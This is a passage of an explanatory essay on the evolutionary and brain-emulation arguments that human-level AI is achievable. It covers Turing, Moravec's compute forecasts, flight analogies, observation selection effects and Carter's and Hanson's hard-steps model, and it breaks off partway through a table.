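# Evolutionary and brain-emulation arguments that human-level AI is achievable

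## What the two arguments claim, and the ideas they rest on

The evolutionary argument and the emulation argument support the view that people can build human-level AI, meaning a machine at least as capable as an average human across nearly all cognitive tasks. Both start from the fact that human intelligence already exists in nature. Neither relies on the performance of any particular AI program, so people could debate them long before AI worked well.

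The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without intelligence or a plan, so engineers, who have both, should be able to produce it too, and much faster.

The emulation argument starts from the premise that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to physical laws. With good enough measurements and computers, engineers could copy that machine in software, and the copy would be about as capable as the original.

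In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out both arguments in numbered premises to support the first stage of the case for an "intelligence explosion." The statistician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better machine than itself, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion." Chalmers splits the case for it into three stages: first there will be human-level AI, then AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, then AI as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The evolutionary and emulation arguments support only the first stage, but the other two depend on it.

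"Human-level" here refers to what a machine does. Some philosophers, including John Searle and Ned Block, have argued that a system could duplicate human behavior and still lack understanding or a mind. Chalmers sets that dispute aside by measuring intelligence wholly by behavior, so a reader can agree with Searle and still accept that human-level AI is coming. The term also doesn't require a machine to match people equally in every domain. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) count any system that matches or exceeds humans in virtually all domains. They think an even match is unlikely, except perhaps in a close copy of a human brain, because software was already superhuman in many fields when they wrote.

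### Possible, reachable, soon

People use these arguments to support three conclusions of different strengths, and they often shift between them. The weakest is that human-level AI is physically possible, meaning that no law of nature prevents an artifact from being that capable. A stronger one is that engineers can build it with the abilities, money and computers that people will actually have. The strongest is that they will build it soon.

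The existence of brains most directly supports the claim that intelligence is physically possible. Brains consist of ordinary matter, so matter in the right arrangement can be intelligent. To conclude that engineers can build such intelligence, one has to add a claim about how engineers compare with evolution, or about how well they can measure and copy a brain. To conclude that they will do it soon, one also needs a claim about the speed of progress. Similarly, physicists could learn from the Sun that nuclear fusion releases energy, but not how to build a fusion power station or when one would open.

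*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) starts from a thesis in the theory of computation that an idealized computer with unlimited time and memory can compute anything a physical system can. If the thesis is true, such a computer could reproduce the activity of a brain. The paper adds that this would not show the computation to be feasible, because a task can be computable in principle and still need more steps than any real machine will ever perform.

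Someone can be sure that human-level AI is achievable and still think it may take centuries. In IEEE Spectrum's survey of experts, *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*, the economist Robin Hanson had no doubt that engineers would eventually build computers as capable as the brain. He said it would happen within a century or so if people managed to emulate brains, and would take two to four centuries if not.

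Chalmers defends the premise that there will be AI "before long," by which he means within centuries, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it. His personal estimate was that human-level AI before 2100 was somewhat more likely than not. Shulman and Bostrom give a shorter timescale than his premise does when they list him among those who think human evolution shows AI to be "not just possible but feasible within this century."

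### Natural selection as a search

The evolutionary argument depends on a contrast between evolution and engineers. Ayala (2007), in *Darwin's Greatest Discovery*, describes evolution as a two-step process. First, mutation, a random change in an organism's hereditary material, produces new variants. Then, through selection, variants that help their carriers survive and reproduce become more common over the generations, and harmful ones die out.

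Antibiotic resistance, for example, evolves without anything aiming at it. A drug kills nearly all the tuberculosis bacteria in a patient, but one in several million may carry a mutation that protects it. The survivors multiply and spread to other people, and eventually the drug stops working.

Computer scientists would call evolution a search, a process that generates candidates, tests them and keeps the ones that pass. The test is reproduction, so evolution favors intelligence only where it helps an organism reproduce. Evolution has no general tendency toward greater intelligence or complexity. Bacteria have existed for about 3.5 billion years, and Ayala notes that modern bacterial species appear no more complex than their ancient ancestors.

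The search also lacks foresight. An engineer can keep working on a machine that does nothing yet because she knows what the finished one will do, but natural selection favors a half-built organ only if it is already useful. Doctors take advantage of this when they prescribe several antibiotics together, since the others still kill a bacterium that resists only one. If a mutation against one drug turns up in one bacterium in a million, then mutations against three drugs turn up together in about one in a million trillion (10^18). A very sick patient carries billions or trillions of bacteria, so it is very unlikely that any of them has all three.

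Natural selection can produce complex organs when each small step brings some benefit. Living mollusks have eyes at many stages of complexity. A limpet has a patch of pigmented cells, other species have a cup or a pinhole, and an octopus has an eye as complex as a human one, with a cornea, lens and retina. Much of the debate about the evolutionary argument is about whether human intelligence evolved mostly through small, beneficial steps, as the octopus's eye did, or whether it also required some hard steps, which are changes so improbable that a typical planet would stop being habitable before they happened.

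### Neurons, synapses and emulation

The emulation argument relies on some facts about brains. A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and fires a brief electrical pulse if those signals are strong enough. A synapse is a junction through which one neuron affects another. Shulman and Bostrom put the number of neurons at about 10^5 in a fruit fly and just under 10^11 in a human.

Synapses far outnumber neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a map of one cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex that contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, or more than 4,000 synapses per neuron. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. An emulation also needs information about how each neuron responds to signals, which a connectome does not provide.

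The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator is a program that lets one computer run software written for another by imitating the other machine's low-level functions. Sandberg and Bostrom applied the term to brains and contrasted it with simulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces their internal causes, at some chosen level of detail.

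Zanichelli and colleagues explain the difference with a language model, a program that learns to predict text, trained on one person's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very convincingly. Ask it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, though, and it will probably make something up. A true emulation of the writer's brain would contain the physical trace of that memory, and could either retrieve it or report that there was none. The diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it, so no amount of training on the diary could recover the rest. The model is a simulation, and a good one only on the kind of material it has seen. (Some authors use the words more loosely. Chalmers defines emulation as a close simulation of internal processes.)

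The phrase "at some chosen level of detail" is important in this definition. A program that emulates an old computer tracks the bits in its memory and how its processor changes them. It can ignore the electrical currents in the chips because small differences in the currents don't change the bits. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Brain emulation requires a similar separation at some level between single atoms and the whole brain, so that a model can leave out everything finer and still behave correctly.

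If there is such a level, building the emulation requires an inventory of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. It also requires enough understanding of brain function to know which details to record, but not a theory of how the parts produce thought. This is a large part of the argument's appeal, because it offers a route to human-level AI even if nobody is close to explaining intelligence.

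### Counting computation

Whether engineers could copy a brain, or rerun something like evolution on a computer, depends partly on how much arithmetic the job takes. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measures the total amount of work, while FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures how fast a machine does it. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) gives the formula relating them: work = rate × time.

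A year has about 3×10^7 seconds. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s, which is within the range of modern AI hardware, does 10^15 × 3×10^7 = 3×10^22 FLOP if it runs at full speed for a year. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives two ways to estimate the computation used to train an AI system. One is to multiply the hardware's speed by the training time, as above, and the other is to count the operations directly.

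People often confuse the two units, partly because "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" look alike. In the discussion under *Avoid the abbreviation "FLOPs"*, one participant corrects a comparison between the human brain and GPT-3, a 2020 language model, in which the total computation used to train GPT-3 had been treated as a rate. On the same figures, the training used as much computation as a brain does in 10 million seconds, or around 100 days.

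An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. For example, 10^26 FLOP is one order of magnitude more than 10^25 FLOP, the amount of training computation at which the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose systems (*What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, 2024). About 330 of the chips above could do 10^25 FLOP in a year, and 10^26 FLOP would take about 3,300.

The gaps in this debate are often much larger than that. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a very simple model of one neuron needs about 1,000 FLOP/s. A Hodgkin–Huxley model, which simulates the electrical currents across the cell's membrane, needs about 1,200,000 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons running at natural speed, the totals are roughly 10^14 and 10^17 FLOP/s, a difference of three orders of magnitude that comes entirely from the choice of how much detail to include.

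### Observation selection effects and Bayes' rule

*Anthropic Bias* (Bostrom, 2002) opens with an example credited to the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Someone catches a hundred fish in a pond, and every one is longer than six inches. If small fish can slip through the net, this doesn't show that the pond has none, because the catch would look the same however many there were.

This is a selection effect, a bias that comes from the way someone gathers data. An observation selection effect is one that arises because every observation needs an observer. People find that intelligent life evolved on their planet, but they would find this whether such life evolved on most Earth-like planets or on only one in a trillion, provided that it evolved on at least one. Bostrom imagines a telepathic survey of every intelligent species in the cosmos. All of them would report that intelligent life evolved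 on their planet, so the survey would not reveal how often that happens.

Bayes' rule makes it possible to say how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. It is simplest with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. In this form the rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

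*Introduction to Bayes' rule* works through an example of a medical test. Out of 100 students, 20 are sick and 80 are healthy, so the prior odds of sickness are 1 to 4. The test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 3 to 4, so a student with a positive result has a 3 in 7 chance of being sick, about 43%. Counting the students gives the same answer, since 18 sick students and 24 healthy ones test positive.

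Strong evidence can still leave a claim improbable. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Prediction and Odds* (2022), certain eye problems are ten times as common in people with Marfan's syndrome, a rare genetic disease, as in everyone else. Only one person in 15,000 has the disease, so a patient with those eye problems has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of having it.

Suppose two hypotheses about the pond start at even odds, one that all the fish are longer than six inches and the other that half of them are. If the net catches fish of every size equally well and brings up ten long ones, that result was certain under the first hypothesis and had a probability of 1 in 1,024 under the second, so the odds move to 1,024 to 1 in favor of the first. If the net catches only long fish, ten long fish were certain under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay even.

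One of the main objections to the evolutionary argument is that we would find that intelligence had evolved on our planet whether this happens often or almost never, so our existence is not evidence that it happens often. Whether that is right depends on how probable you should consider your own existence under each hypothesis. Philosophers have proposed competing rules for this, chiefly the Self-Sampling Assumption and the Self-Indication Assumption. Under the first, you reason as if you were randomly drawn from the observers who actually exist. Under the second, your existence favors hypotheses with more observers. The two rules can give different likelihood ratios for the same fact.

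## Turing and Moravec: nature's success as a reason for confidence, 1950–1999

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), a founder of computer science, compared building an intelligent machine with evolution. The paper is best known for the "imitation game," in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected digital computers to play the game well by the end of the century, but he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for this and spent most of the paper answering objections.

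### Turing's child machine

Turing thought the hardware was nearly good enough. He guessed that a machine would need to store about 10^9 binary digits to play the imitation game, at a time when 10^7 was practicable, and the parts of existing computers worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He thought the program would be harder. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people could finish the job in fifty years if none of their work was discarded (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 is about 1.1×10^9).

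Turing wanted a quicker way to simulate an adult's mind than programming it directly. An adult's mind depends on its state at birth, its education and its other experience, so a programmer could instead simulate a child's mind and then teach the program. Turing hoped a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, because then the program would be easy to write.

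Turing did not expect anyone to get the child machine right the first time. The experimenter would have to build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to that structure correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment takes the place of natural selection.

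Turing gave two reasons for hoping that an experimenter could work faster than evolution. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure whether a change is an improvement, and an intelligent experimenter should be able to find out sooner. The experimenter also isn't limited to random mutations, since someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

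Turing used evolution as a model for a method. He didn't argue that AI must be achievable because evolution produced people. His own trial gave the method little support. He taught one child machine a few things, but his teaching was too unorthodox for him to count the experiment as a success. Still, he gave two reasons to think that engineers search better than evolution does, an assumption the evolutionary argument needs.

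He also answered the objection that a digital computer, which works in discrete steps, seems unable to mimic a brain, because a small error in the size of the impulse reaching a neuron can make a large difference to the impulse leaving it. Turing replied that a digital computer can't predict the exact outputs of an analog calculating machine either, but it can give similar answers with a similar scatter, and an interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two apart. That is enough for human-level AI, which depends only on what a machine does, though not for predicting what a particular person will do next.

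### Moravec's argument

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher who was then a student at Stanford, treated evolution's success as a reason for confidence. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, pointed out that evolution had worked with limited time and materials. Finding the best arrangement of a set of parts usually means trying a number of possibilities that grows exponentially with the number of parts. Thirty parts with two options each have 2^30 combinations, about a billion. Building in stages takes far fewer trials. A designer who settles the same thirty parts in six groups of five has only 32 combinations to try per group, or 192 in all, plus some work to fit the groups together. The resulting design is usually bulkier and less efficient than the best one.

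Evolution built in stages too, from amino acids to proteins, cells, organs and animals, and took about two billion years to get from inanimate matter to a technological civilization. Moravec thought human culture runs the same kind of search orders of magnitude faster, partly because people share ideas and can predict how simple trials will turn out. He concluded that nature's examples of intelligence, including octopuses and other clever animals, "should give us great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order." He compared the situation to aviation, where birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before anyone built an aircraft.

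Moravec also used an analogy with aviation to argue that a lack of computing power was holding AI back. Flight is extremely difficult with a weak, heavy engine, but with enough power even a shingle will fly. He thought AI researchers were wasting effort on clever shortcuts that might not exist. One of his calculations assumed 40 billion neurons that could each switch on or off a thousand times a second, for a total of 4×10^13 bits per second. This was about a million times the maximum power of the PDP-10, a standard computer in AI laboratories. He thought engineers could close the gap in ten years.

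His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, doubted this in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976). McCarthy saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and thought that existing computers could probably achieve it if programmed well enough. He also objected to any inference from animals' use of networks of neurons, because "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution." But he shared Moravec's general optimism and allowed that the shortest path to AI might include the millionfold increase.

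Moravec later estimated, in an exchange with Hanson (1998) in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, that evolution had needed no more than about 10^18 "survival experiments," including all the failures. He therefore assumed that engineers could reach AI with a feasible amount of trial and error. He added that evolution had taken small steps, each bringing some advantage, and that engineers could find such steps too, especially since they can look up some of the answers in biology.

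Moravec didn't explain how he arrived at 10^18. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate that 10^19 insects are alive today, so his figure can cover only a small fraction of the animals that natural selection has acted on. He also took for granted that evolution's success on Earth was not a rare stroke of luck.

### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec spent more effort on the question of how much computing power a human-level machine would need. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it well, and robot vision programs already did similar work. He calculated in three steps:

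1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, about ten times a second. That makes 10^7 detections per second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so it takes 10^7 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second to match the retina. This is 1,000 MIPS, where one MIPS is a million instructions per second.
3. The brain has a volume of 1,500 cubic centimeters, about 100,000 times that of the retina. Matching the whole brain therefore takes 1,000 × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

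This estimate is for efficient programs that do the same job as groups of about a thousand neurons. It allows only about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec said was probably too few to simulate a real one, so brain emulation would need more.

The third step is the least secure. Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote *Whole Brain Emulation*, pointed out in the same commentary that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Scaling by neurons would cut the estimate to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. Moravec replied that volume was the better guide, because evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice as large, and so should get the most computation it can from each unit of volume. He conceded that the retina might not be typical, because it has to be thin and transparent, and he couldn't say whether that made it more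 or less computationally dense than other brain tissue.

Sandberg also tried a calculation that didn't use the retina. He supposed that the cortex has about 10^8 columns, or clusters of around 100 neurons, with 10^14 links between them that each carry 100 signals a second. At one instruction per signal, that comes to 10^16 instructions per second, or 10 billion MIPS. The estimates in this exchange range from 10^6 to 10^10 MIPS. If computers double in power every year, that factor of 10,000 moves the forecast date by only about 13 years.

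Moravec thought that chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would need about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Moravec rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS when playing chess, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would explain why the two were about evenly matched. This is a weak check, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and a tenth or a hundredth would have been just as plausible.

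### How the forecast fared

Moravec asked when 100 million MIPS would cost about $1,000, because he didn't expect anyone to use a supercomputer to imitate one person when there were already millions of people. Computer power had doubled every two years after the Second World War, then every 18 months in the 1980s, and by the late 1990s it seemed to be doubling every year. At that rate, it would grow from 100 MIPS to 100 million MIPS in 20 years, since 2^20 is about a million. He predicted that cheap machines would reach this level in the 2020s.

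He had made such forecasts before, and Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described how they changed:

| Forecast | Operations per second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked microprocessors, with funding on the scale of the Apollo program | Mid-1980s |
| End of the 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer | About 2000 |
| *Mind Children* (1988) | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
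| *Robot* (1999) | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The first forecast failed because nobody paid for the project. The second came true, since the largest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, but by then Moravec had raised the requirement a hundredfold. Supercomputers soon passed the new figure as well. Shulman and Bostrom put Japan's K computer at 10^16 FLOP/s in 2012. Cheap computers improved more slowly than Moravec had assumed, taking about 6.7 years to improve tenfold, or about two years to double. Even so, his date for the hardware was about right, since by the early 2020s graphics cards that cost around $1,000 could do roughly 10^14 low-precision operations per second, at least on highly parallel work.

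This doesn't confirm that 10^14 is the right figure for a brain, or that human-level software follows once the hardware exists. Moravec himself expected a delay. In *Rise of the Robots*, he wrote that robots with this much computing power would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. He had predicted in the opening of *Mind Children* (quoted in Kirkus Reviews, 1988) that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years, or by 2038. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) also compared estimates of the brain's processing power with trends in hardware, and argued that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the 21st century.

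Moravec expected the software to follow because he thought computing power determined the pace of AI research. By his account, most AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, and the field made little progress. Then the available power began to double yearly, and programs learned to recognize speech and steer cars. Hanson objected that Moravec had picked his examples from fields such as chess and speech recognition, which many researchers had avoided because they thought computer speed was the limit there. Those researchers chose problems where they thought the limit was the amount of knowledge in their programs, and Hanson said Moravec had given no reason to expect faster computers to help as much with those. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both enormous computing power and enormous knowledge. He granted that other bottlenecks would appear if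 a few researchers suddenly received vastly more computing power.

### What birds show about difficulty

Birds prove that heavy objects can fly, but not how long engineers will take to build one that does. *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, a *New York Times* editorial, used birds to estimate this in October 1903, about ten weeks before the Wright brothers flew. It supposed that a bird might need 1,000 years to evolve easy flight from rudimentary wings, or 10,000 years from no wings. It then suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might need one million to ten million years to build a working flying machine.

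The editorial's figures imply that engineers work a thousand times more slowly than evolution, while Moravec thought they work much faster. Both started from the fact that flight had evolved, so that fact can't show which is right. In slides on the evolutionary argument, Shulman says evolution's success puts an upper bound on how hard a problem is, and that the problem should be much easier for engineers if intelligence greatly speeds up the search. Evidence for that speedup has to come from elsewhere. The history of aviation provides some, but it is only one case.

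*Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* offers some support for Moravec's claim about power. Kokotajlo and a research assistant collected data on early engines and found that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. By analogy, human-level AI might arrive soon after computers match the brain in computing power. Kokotajlo considers this weak evidence and would like to see a study of other inventions with natural counterparts.

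The Wrights, however, wrote before their first powered flight that engines were already light and powerful enough, and that the remaining obstacle was balance and steering, in a passage quoted in *The Wright Brothers*. Kokotajlo thinks that engines determined the decade in which powered flight was achieved, while insight and experiment determined who achieved it first. A good enough engine was necessary, but the Wrights' account suggests that it was not sufficient. McCarthy had said something similar about computing power.

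Engineers also succeeded without copying birds. Ford (2019) argues that a focus on feathers and flapping misdirected early attempts, and that progress came from questions about lift and stability. Aircraft are useful even though they still don't match birds in every respect. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compared how far animals and machines can carry a given weight on a given amount of energy, and found that an albatross does two to eight times as well as a Boeing 747, the best of the machines.

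Kokotajlo applies this to brains. Evolution would have produced complicated, efficient brains even if a larger, simpler network could do the same job, because a larger brain uses more energy and makes an animal less mobile. To show that AI is hard, a critic therefore has to name a feature of the brain that is both necessary for AI and difficult to engineer. The ability to learn from few examples is a candidate, because a machine that needs far more experience than a person might never get enough to run a company well. Kokotajlo finds this argument good but isn't yet convinced, because someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that aircraft would need a bird's energy efficiency.

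### Wings and brains

A brain design is harder to test than a wing design because a brain has to learn. An engineer can put a model wing in a wind tunnel and measure its lift right away. A newborn brain can do little of what an adult brain can, so anyone testing a brain design has to educate the brain first. Turing's procedure has the same drawback, since each trial requires a separate education.

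Learning makes the job smaller in another way. Moravec noted that the human genome holds only a few billion bits, while the brain has about 10^14 synapses. If each synapse stores one byte, as he assumed, the brain holds nearly 10^15 bits, over a hundred thousand times as much as the genome. Genes can therefore specify only how a brain grows and learns, not each connection in the adult brain. Engineers would only have to find rules for growth and learning that work as well.

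This supports Turing's plan to build a child machine, but not his hope that its program would be easy to write. The genome's few billion bits are at least as long as the program he thought would take sixty people fifty years. Much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, so the part that does could be far smaller. But if evolution filled even a modest part of the genome with instincts and specialized ways of learning, a newborn brain is not much like the blank notebook Turing compared it to.

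Each animal has to learn for itself, but Moravec pointed out that engineers can copy what one machine has learned to other machines. He expected manufacturers to train programs on large computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, and then install the results in every robot they sold. Companies now build AI systems in much the same way.

Flight and intelligence also differ as evidence about what evolution can easily do. People could have found themselves on a planet where nothing had evolved to fly but not, as Shulman notes, on one where intelligence had never evolved.

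## Carter and Hanson: why success on Earth may say little, 1983–1998

The physicist Brandon Carter worked out what follows from this difference between flight and intelligence, though he was writing about life on other planets. Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, argued that the evolution of intelligence on Earth is no evidence that intelligence evolves easily, and that the date at which it evolved suggests it hardly ever does. Either conclusion would weaken the evolutionary argument, because Moravec and others had assumed that what happened on Earth was roughly what evolution can normally do.

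Carter illustrated the first conclusion with a mousetrap, an example similar to Eddington's fishing net. If the trap is too small for rats, catching a mouse can't show whether mice or rats are eating the wheat in a barn. Similarly, the first planet that people examine for life has to be their own, so it would be a mistake to infer from life on Earth that life is common. Finding life on a second planet, picked at random, would be evidence that it is. Carter credited the biologist Francis Crick with making the same point in 1981, when Crick proposed calling the mistake "the statistical fallacy."

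People who accept the Self-Indication Assumption can reject Carter's reasoning, because that rule counts against any theory on which observers are rare.

### Two timescales that roughly match

Evolution took about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilization on Earth. The Sun burns hydrogen steadily for about 10 billion years, which Carter took as the time during which the Earth could support life. The two figures differ by a factor of only about two, and he thought this needed explaining because they have unrelated causes. Evolution is slow because living things are complicated, and the Sun burns slowly because gravity is a weak force.

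He then asked how long intelligence would take to evolve on average on a planet like Earth if conditions stayed favorable forever. Biologists don't know enough to calculate this expected time, so Carter considered how it might compare with the Sun's lifetime:

- **Far shorter.** Intelligence would usually appear early, and people should find themselves near a much younger Sun. Carter could think of no particular reason for a long delay, so he rejected this.
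- **About the same.** This would fit the date, but it needs a coincidence. The expected time could lie anywhere in an enormous range and would have to land close to an unrelated number. Carter was willing to consider this only if evidence ruled out both alternatives.
- **Far longer.** On nearly every planet, the star would fail before intelligence appeared. The exceptions would be planets where evolution went unusually fast, and all observers would live on those. Most of them would still arrive fairly late, because finishing very early takes even more luck.

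Carter concluded that the expected time for intelligent life to evolve is probably far longer than the Sun's lifetime, and therefore that civilizations are extremely rare. He called the evidence rather strong, though not watertight.

The date when intelligence arose on Earth provides evidence about how hard it is to evolve that the mere fact of its arising does not. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, imagines that intelligence had arisen in the first 1% of the Earth's habitable period. This would be very likely if intelligence were very easy to evolve and very unlikely if it were hard. On recent estimates of that period, humans arrived about four fifths of the way through, which counts against intelligence being very easy to evolve.

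How strongly the late date suggests that intelligence is hard to evolve depends on what someone believed beforehand. Shulman and Bostrom say Carter starts from a very broad probability distribution, with little of the probability between 10^9 and 10^10 years. If someone considers every power of ten from 10^6 to 10^16 years equally likely, one tenth of the probability lies between 10^9 and 10^10 years and six tenths lies above. Once the late date rules out the short times, the odds are about six to one that the expected time exceeds 10 billion years. If the range had stopped at 10^11 years, the odds would be only about even. Carter's argument therefore works only if people take very long expected times seriously from the start, because the date itself doesn't determine how far the range should extend.

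When Carter presented the paper, the astronomer William McCrea said it seemed almost as though evolution had to anticipate a catastrophe. Carter replied that the end of the habitable period has no influence on what happened before it. If stars never failed, advanced life would eventually become far more common, and most civilizations would appear much later. The end of the habitable period only prevents those late civilizations from existing, so all observers live on planets where observers evolved in time.

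### Why evolution might need luck

Carter calculated that natural selection can spread helpful mutations through a large population in a few thousand generations, even if their advantage is only about 1%. Because sexual reproduction lets many mutations spread at once, a species like ours could change greatly in less than 100,000 years. By this estimate, evolution on Earth took tens of thousands of times longer than it would have if selection had always pushed strongly toward the present outcome. Selection instead favored whatever helped at the time, and conditions kept changing.

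This part of the paper gives the evolutionary argument some support, because an engineer can keep working toward one goal. But the calculation assumes that every change along the way brings an advantage.

Carter next modeled the path to civilization as a series of necessary steps. Each step has a constant chance of happening per unit of time, which depends on how often conditions favor it. Eyes have a short expected wait because even a crude light detector is useful almost anywhere. Wings seem harder, since only a few lineages have evolved them and a rudimentary wing is usually a burden. As far as Carter knew, no organism on Earth had freely turning wheels, so he thought their expected wait was probably much longer than the age of the Earth. Steps with short waits are almost certain to happen in time, so Carter could drop them from the model and keep only the hard steps.

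Wheels also show that a step can be hard for evolution and easy for engineers, since people use them in the simplest machines. So if Carter is right, human-level AI may still be feasible, but evolution's success gives much less reason to think so. If intelligence appears on only one suitable planet in 10^20, Moravec's 10^18 "survival experiments" cover only the search on the planet that succeeded. A full count would include all the failures elsewhere.

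### The mathematics of hard steps

Suppose a step has a constant chance λ of happening per year. The chance that it happens within t years is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very nearly λt when λt is much smaller than 1. For example, a step with an expected wait of 100 billion years has about a 1% chance of happening within a billion years, and about a 2% chance within two billion.

For n hard steps, the chance that all of them have happened by time t is about

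λ₁t × λ₂t × … × λₙt = (λ₁λ₂…λₙ) × t^n

If the steps have to happen in a fixed order, only one of the n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible orders counts, so the chance is n! times smaller. Whether or not the order is fixed, the chance grows as t^n. With three hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is eight times as likely to produce intelligence.

In Carter's model, ten steps that would on average take a hundred times the Sun's lifetime to complete have about a 10^−20 chance of finishing in time. He considered a chance this low more than enough to make our civilization the only one in the visible universe. Even a single step would probably make our civilization unique in our galaxy if the expected wait were more than 10^10 times the Sun's lifetime.

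Now consider only the planets that succeed before their habitable period ends at time T. The share of them that had already finished by some earlier time t is the chance of finishing by t divided by the chance of finishing by T:

share finished by t = (t/T)^n

The rates λ appear in both chances and cancel. Among successful planets, the date of success therefore depends on the number of hard steps, not their difficulty.

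The average completion time under this distribution is nT/(n + 1), which leaves an average of T/(n + 1) before the planet becomes uninhabitable. The average gap between consecutive hard steps is also T/(n + 1). When steps are very unlikely, the times at which a successful planet completes its n steps look like n points dropped at random on a line of length T. Joining the ends of the line makes a circle, and the join can be treated as one more random point. The circle then has n + 1 random points separated by n + 1 gaps, which all have the same average length because nothing distinguishes one from another. These gaps include the wait for the first step and the time left after the last.

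These are only averages. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, notes that the dates of individual steps typically vary by at least as much as the average gap, so a fossil record with somewhat uneven gaps can still fit the model.

### Hanson's locks

Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, used the model in explaining why astronomers see no alien civilizations, and illustrated it with locks. Someone has one hour to open five locks in order by trial and error. The locks have one, two, three, four and five dials, with ten numbers on each dial, so every lock takes ten times as long on average as the one before. Very few people will open all five in time (about one in 10,000, on these figures). Hanson calculated the average times for those who do:

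| Lock | Expected time with no deadline (hours) | Average time when all five open within the hour (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | – | 0.24 |

The two easiest locks take about as long as usual. The four-dial and five-dial locks take the same time, although the five-dial lock is ten times harder, because anyone who spent much longer on either ran out of time. The three-dial lock, whose expected time equals the deadline, takes slightly less time than those two.

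Someone who heard only about the successes could tell that the first two locks were easy, but not how hard the others were. Shulman and Bostrom add that a lock with an expected time of a million years would still take an average of 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the successful attempts. Replacing the five-dial lock with this one would make success almost 90 million times rarer, but the successful attempts would look practically the same.

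The same goes for evolution. Suppose the fossil record shows that a certain change took 500 million years. If this was a hard step, its expected wait might have been 10 billion years or 10^100 years, and the record would look alike either way. As with the locks, it would be a mistake to infer from the 500 million years that the step normally takes about that long.

### How many hard steps?

The time remaining is evidence about the number of hard steps, because a long series of them would usually finish close to the deadline. Shulman and Bostrom use a habitable period of about 5.5 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion remain, so intelligence appeared after 4.4 billion years, or 80% of the way through. With n hard steps, the share of successful planets that finish at least this early is 0.8^n. The table also shows the share that finish in the first half of the period, because Carter believed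 in 1983 that the Sun was about halfway through its life.

| Hard steps | Average time left out of 5.5 billion years | Share finished by 80% | Share finished by 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 billion years | 0.80 | 0.50 |
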